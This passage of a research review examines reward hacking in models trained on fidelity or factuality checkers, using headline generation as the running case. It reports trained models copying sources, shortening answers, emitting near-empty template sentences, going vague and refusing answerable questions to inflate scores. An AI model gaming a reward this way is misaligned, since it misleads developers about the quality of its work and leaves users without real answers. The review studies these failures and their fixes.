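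The simulated audiences also gave every text their full attention. A film character had to choose one of two posts and could not scroll past both, so winning 57.5% of the choices does not measure how many people would click. El and Zou acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may also have preferred texts that sounded like its own writing. Jung and An found with the Upworthy headlines that untrained models are unreliable judges of what real readers click. The simulation's agreement with people on sales pitches does not show whether it would work for headlines.

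Changing a belief is even less like getting a click, because the juror has to accept a claim before its belief moves, whereas a reader may click on a headline because she doubts it. Wei and colleagues also told the stubborn juror to discount vague arguments, so the belief reward favoured speeches full of specific detail, much of it invented. But a headline can win clicks by giving no details. A penalty like theirs would not deter such a headline, and neither experiment tested a reward that would encourage one.

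## How models exploit the fidelity term itself

A fidelity term is also a proxy. It measures how much of a text a checker accepts, so a model can raise the score without describing its source any better. The clearest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have trained models on fidelity without an engagement reward. Those models learned to copy the source, write less, write sentences with almost no content, or decline to answer.

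### Why copying raises the score

Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, as a search assistant does. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported, according to a 7-billion-parameter checker. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fell in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages, and as authored otherwise.

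Copied sentences seldom fail such a check. One test ran Qwen3.5-9B, an open Alibaba model with 9 billion parameters, on ASQA, a collection of factual questions that call for long answers. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that the model wrote in its own words and 4.2% of those it copied. The checker alone does not explain this gap, because people who labelled 131,087 sentences in another collection found errors in 12.2% of the newly written sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones.

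Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. The number of supported sentences is then n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, gives

reward = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

With the rates for Qwen3.5-9B, s_a is 0.847 and s_c is 0.958, so the reward is 0.847 + 0.111ρ. An answer with no copied sentences would average about 0.85, and one made entirely of copied sentences about 0.96. The model could also increase its reward by raising s_a, as a developer wants, but it would have to get better at describing the passages, whereas it can copy them straight away. Even a difference this small produces a full-sized training signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

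### What the models learned

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA before training and after several kinds of training on this reward. Copying is the share of words in verbatim runs. "Empty sentences" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker accepts when given only the question. Exact match is the share of correct short answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Reward | Copying | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
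|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO came close to the maximum reward while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence the model wrote itself. Copying can't account for the whole gain, because at the original support rates even a fully copied answer would average only about 96. Writing less also raised the reward, because the reward is an average over sentences. An answer with three supported sentences out of four gets 0.75, and deleting the unsupported one raises it to 1.

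The KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues used GRPO's default penalty weight and argue from the tilting formula that no other weight would remove the shortcuts. This failure is more ordinary than the heavy-tailed one Kwa and colleagues described, because the reward here can't exceed 100.

The copying penalty subtracted an amount proportional to the copied share of the answer. Its weight equaled the gap between s_c and s_a in the model's own answers to the training questions, which was meant to remove the advantage of copying. The model then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. The figures for refusals and empty sentences probably overlap, because a checker may accept "The passages do not contain the answer" without reference to any passage. Across all four models and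 five test collections, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part, so many refusals were not caution about missing evidence.

DPO also led to copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only pairs in which both answers copied about equally, but copying still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained with plain GRPO on the same reward, exploited it differently. Its copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it began answering with a template. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8 while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. This vagueness emerged without a separate reward for it. To find phrases that checkers overrate, Ramprasad and Wallace listed the word pairs most typical of the top-scoring fifth of summaries. Reinforcement learning does a similar search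 automatically, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

### Crediting single sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every word in an answer the same training signal. A copied sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely, and a good sentence in a low-scoring answer becomes less likely. Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO would change the probability of sentences from the untrained models. They classed a sentence as grounded if the model wrote it itself, it said more than the question, and the passages supported it. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would make 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the empty ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones more likely.

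Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately, using the graded support credit and the tests for copying and emptiness described earlier. It then compares each sentence with every other sentence in all the model's answers to that question.

Suppose the model writes two answers, each with two grounded sentences. Answer A also has a copied sentence, and answer B has an unsupported one. The original reward is 1 for A and 0.67 for B, so GRPO gives every sentence in A a signal of +1, including the copied one, and every sentence in B a signal of −1, including the two grounded ones. If each grounded sentence instead gets a credit of 1 and the other two sentences get 0, the signal is +0.71 for all four grounded sentences and −1.41 for the copied and unsupported ones.

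The researchers tested this on all 20 combinations of four models and five collections. Compared with the untrained models, the error rate of authored sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. They counted a shortcut whenever copying, emptiness or refusals rose by more than three points, or answers shrank below 85% of their original length. The method produced no shortcuts by that standard, while three other methods of training on support produced at least one in 55 of 60 cases. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B copied 28.6% of its words after training, its answers became slightly longer, and its exact-match score barely changed, at 44.9%.

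Each test seems necessary. Without the copying test, average copying by Qwen3.5-9B rose from 22% to 33%. Without the emptiness test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13% to 19%, and the error rate on questions written by experts doubled.

The improvement looks smaller when people judge it. For 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, annotators compared one authored sentence from before training with one from after. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the later ones, a relative drop of 25%, compared with the 38% the automatic judge found for the same model and collection. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred the trained models' answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained models' in 12, and called the other 41 ties. Chance could explain the difference between 22 and 12.

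The added sentences also did little to make the answers more complete. Answers covered 46.8% of the key points in the reference answers, up from 45.0% before training. This is partly because sentences the model wrote itself replaced copied ones, but the credit also does not favour important facts over minor ones.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are only as reliable as the checker, and that a close paraphrase counts as authored. The method also discourages justified refusals. On questions where the untrained model rightly declined to answer, the automatic judge usually rated the refusal above the trained model's answer. They tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters and ran most of the competing methods only once.

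The emptiness test also misses some vague sentences, which matters for headlines. It catches "The song was released" but not "The song was released in the twentieth century", because the second sentence needs evidence. If the passages give the release year as 1974, that second sentence should pass all three tests and score as high as one that gives the year.

### Shorter and less specific text elsewhere

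In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, a task close to headline writing. The reward combined an entailment model's estimate that the article supported the summary with a KL penalty. With a light penalty, the share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, and the summaries became 18% shorter. With a heavier penalty, the share reached 83.2% and the summaries became 7% shorter. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, halved the length of its summaries even under the heavier penalty.

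The researchers examined 60 summaries for which the entailment model's judgment changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. The summarizer had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced a detail with a broader description in 13. In one summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth".

This didn't make the summaries less useful overall. Human raters judged 78.0% of the lightly penalised model's summaries to be salient, meaning roughly that they conveyed what mattered, compared with 61.6% before training. The original summaries contained many invented details, so losing details often improved them. Raters found 56.6% of the new summaries fully supported, twice the original share but far below the entailment model's 94.7%.

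More recent work on factual accuracy, which usually checks claims against web searches and not a single source, has found related shortcuts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that a reward for precision, the share of claims that are correct, favours short answers because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. They used a modified version:

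precision reward = correct claims / (total claims + 1)

A single correct claim earns 0.5 under this formula and fifty earn 0.98, so the model is rewarded for writing more. Training on this term alone raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7% and correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the new answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time. An extra reward for detail raised the number of correct claims to 38.3 but lowered that preference to 36.9%, because the model was adding true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Replacing the reward for detail with one for relevance raised the preference to 54.4%, with precision at 68.1%.

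Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one model with five published methods, including this one. None clearly improved accuracy, apart from a small gain for Chen and colleagues' method and a misleading result for FAITH. FAITH trains on short factual questions, and its reward accepts any answer that forms part of the correct one. When asked for biographies, the FAITH-trained model gave answers of about one word. It averaged 0.4 correct claims per biography, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet it had the highest precision of all. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and on a limited budget, using a tenth of the original number of steps for Chen and colleagues' method. Their results are therefore better evidence of what behaviour the rewards encourage than of how well each method can work.

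Vagueness can also appear without reinforcement learning. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the level of detail in text from models fine-tuned to be more accurate, and found it vaguer overall than text from the baseline. The paper describes vagueness as one strategy for raising accuracy, separate from declining to answer, and not necessarily a bad one. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) deliberately trains a model to drop its least certain details until the rest meets a requested level of accuracy. Less careful methods remove more detail than necessary. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), a model asked to make claims less specific but more likely to be correct tended to replace every name with "someone" or "something".

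The loss of information is avoidable. *InFact* (2025) trained models to give informative answers and reported that both accuracy and informativeness rose on question answering, mostly because the models gave fewer wrong answers. Like Chen and colleagues' relevance reward, this result suggests that the loss depends on whether the objective rewards useful content.

### What a click reward would change

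None of these experiments included clicks, so applying their results to headlines requires inference. Rewarding clicks as well as fidelity should discourage some of the shortcuts. Few people would click on "The committee approved the revised tariff schedule on Tuesday", even if it came word for word from the article, and fewer still would click on a headline saying that the article gives no answer.

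Copying would still earn reward when the copied words are intriguing. If the bus article quotes a rider as saying "I don't know what I'm going to do", a headline consisting of that quotation would pass any support check and might draw clicks, but it would leave out the news.

Empty headlines are harder for the engagement reward to prevent. "A film was made" would lose clicks, but "A change is coming that every bus rider should know about" contains almost as little information and gives people a reason to click. Training on fidelity alone might produce headlines like "A decision was announced". Adding a reward for clicks would favour vague headlines that arouse curiosity, since these satisfy both terms.

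The fidelity term may even encourage vague headlines. Suppose the generator gets any given detail wrong 5% of the time. A headline that states a subject, an amount and a date will be entirely correct about 86% of the time, while one that states none of them will almost always be correct. If any error reduces the fidelity score to zero and λ is 0.5, specific headlines lose about 0.07 points on average. In the earlier scored example, the specific and vague headlines had the same fidelity, so λ didn't affect the gap between them. Here, raising λ would widen the vague headline's lead. A developer who increased the weight on fidelity after seeing a few false headlines could end up with headlines that contain fewer errors but are also less informative.

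If vague headlines drew fewer clicks, as headlines with question marks did in the Upworthy tests, the engagement reward would discourage vagueness. But a generator writes each headline from the article, so it could learn to be vague only about the kinds of story where vague headlines have drawn clicks.

Sentence-level credit would not transfer to headlines unchanged. Most headlines are a single sentence, and Pham and colleagues note that their comparison is the same as GRPO's for single-sentence answers. The copying test could also favor vague headlines over specific ones. If the article opens by saying that the council expects "bus fares to rise 5% in March", then seven of the eight words in "City bus fares to rise 5% in March" form a verbatim run, and the headline gets no credit. A vague headline would pass the copying test, and the emptiness test could not reject it because there is no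 reader's question to compare it with.
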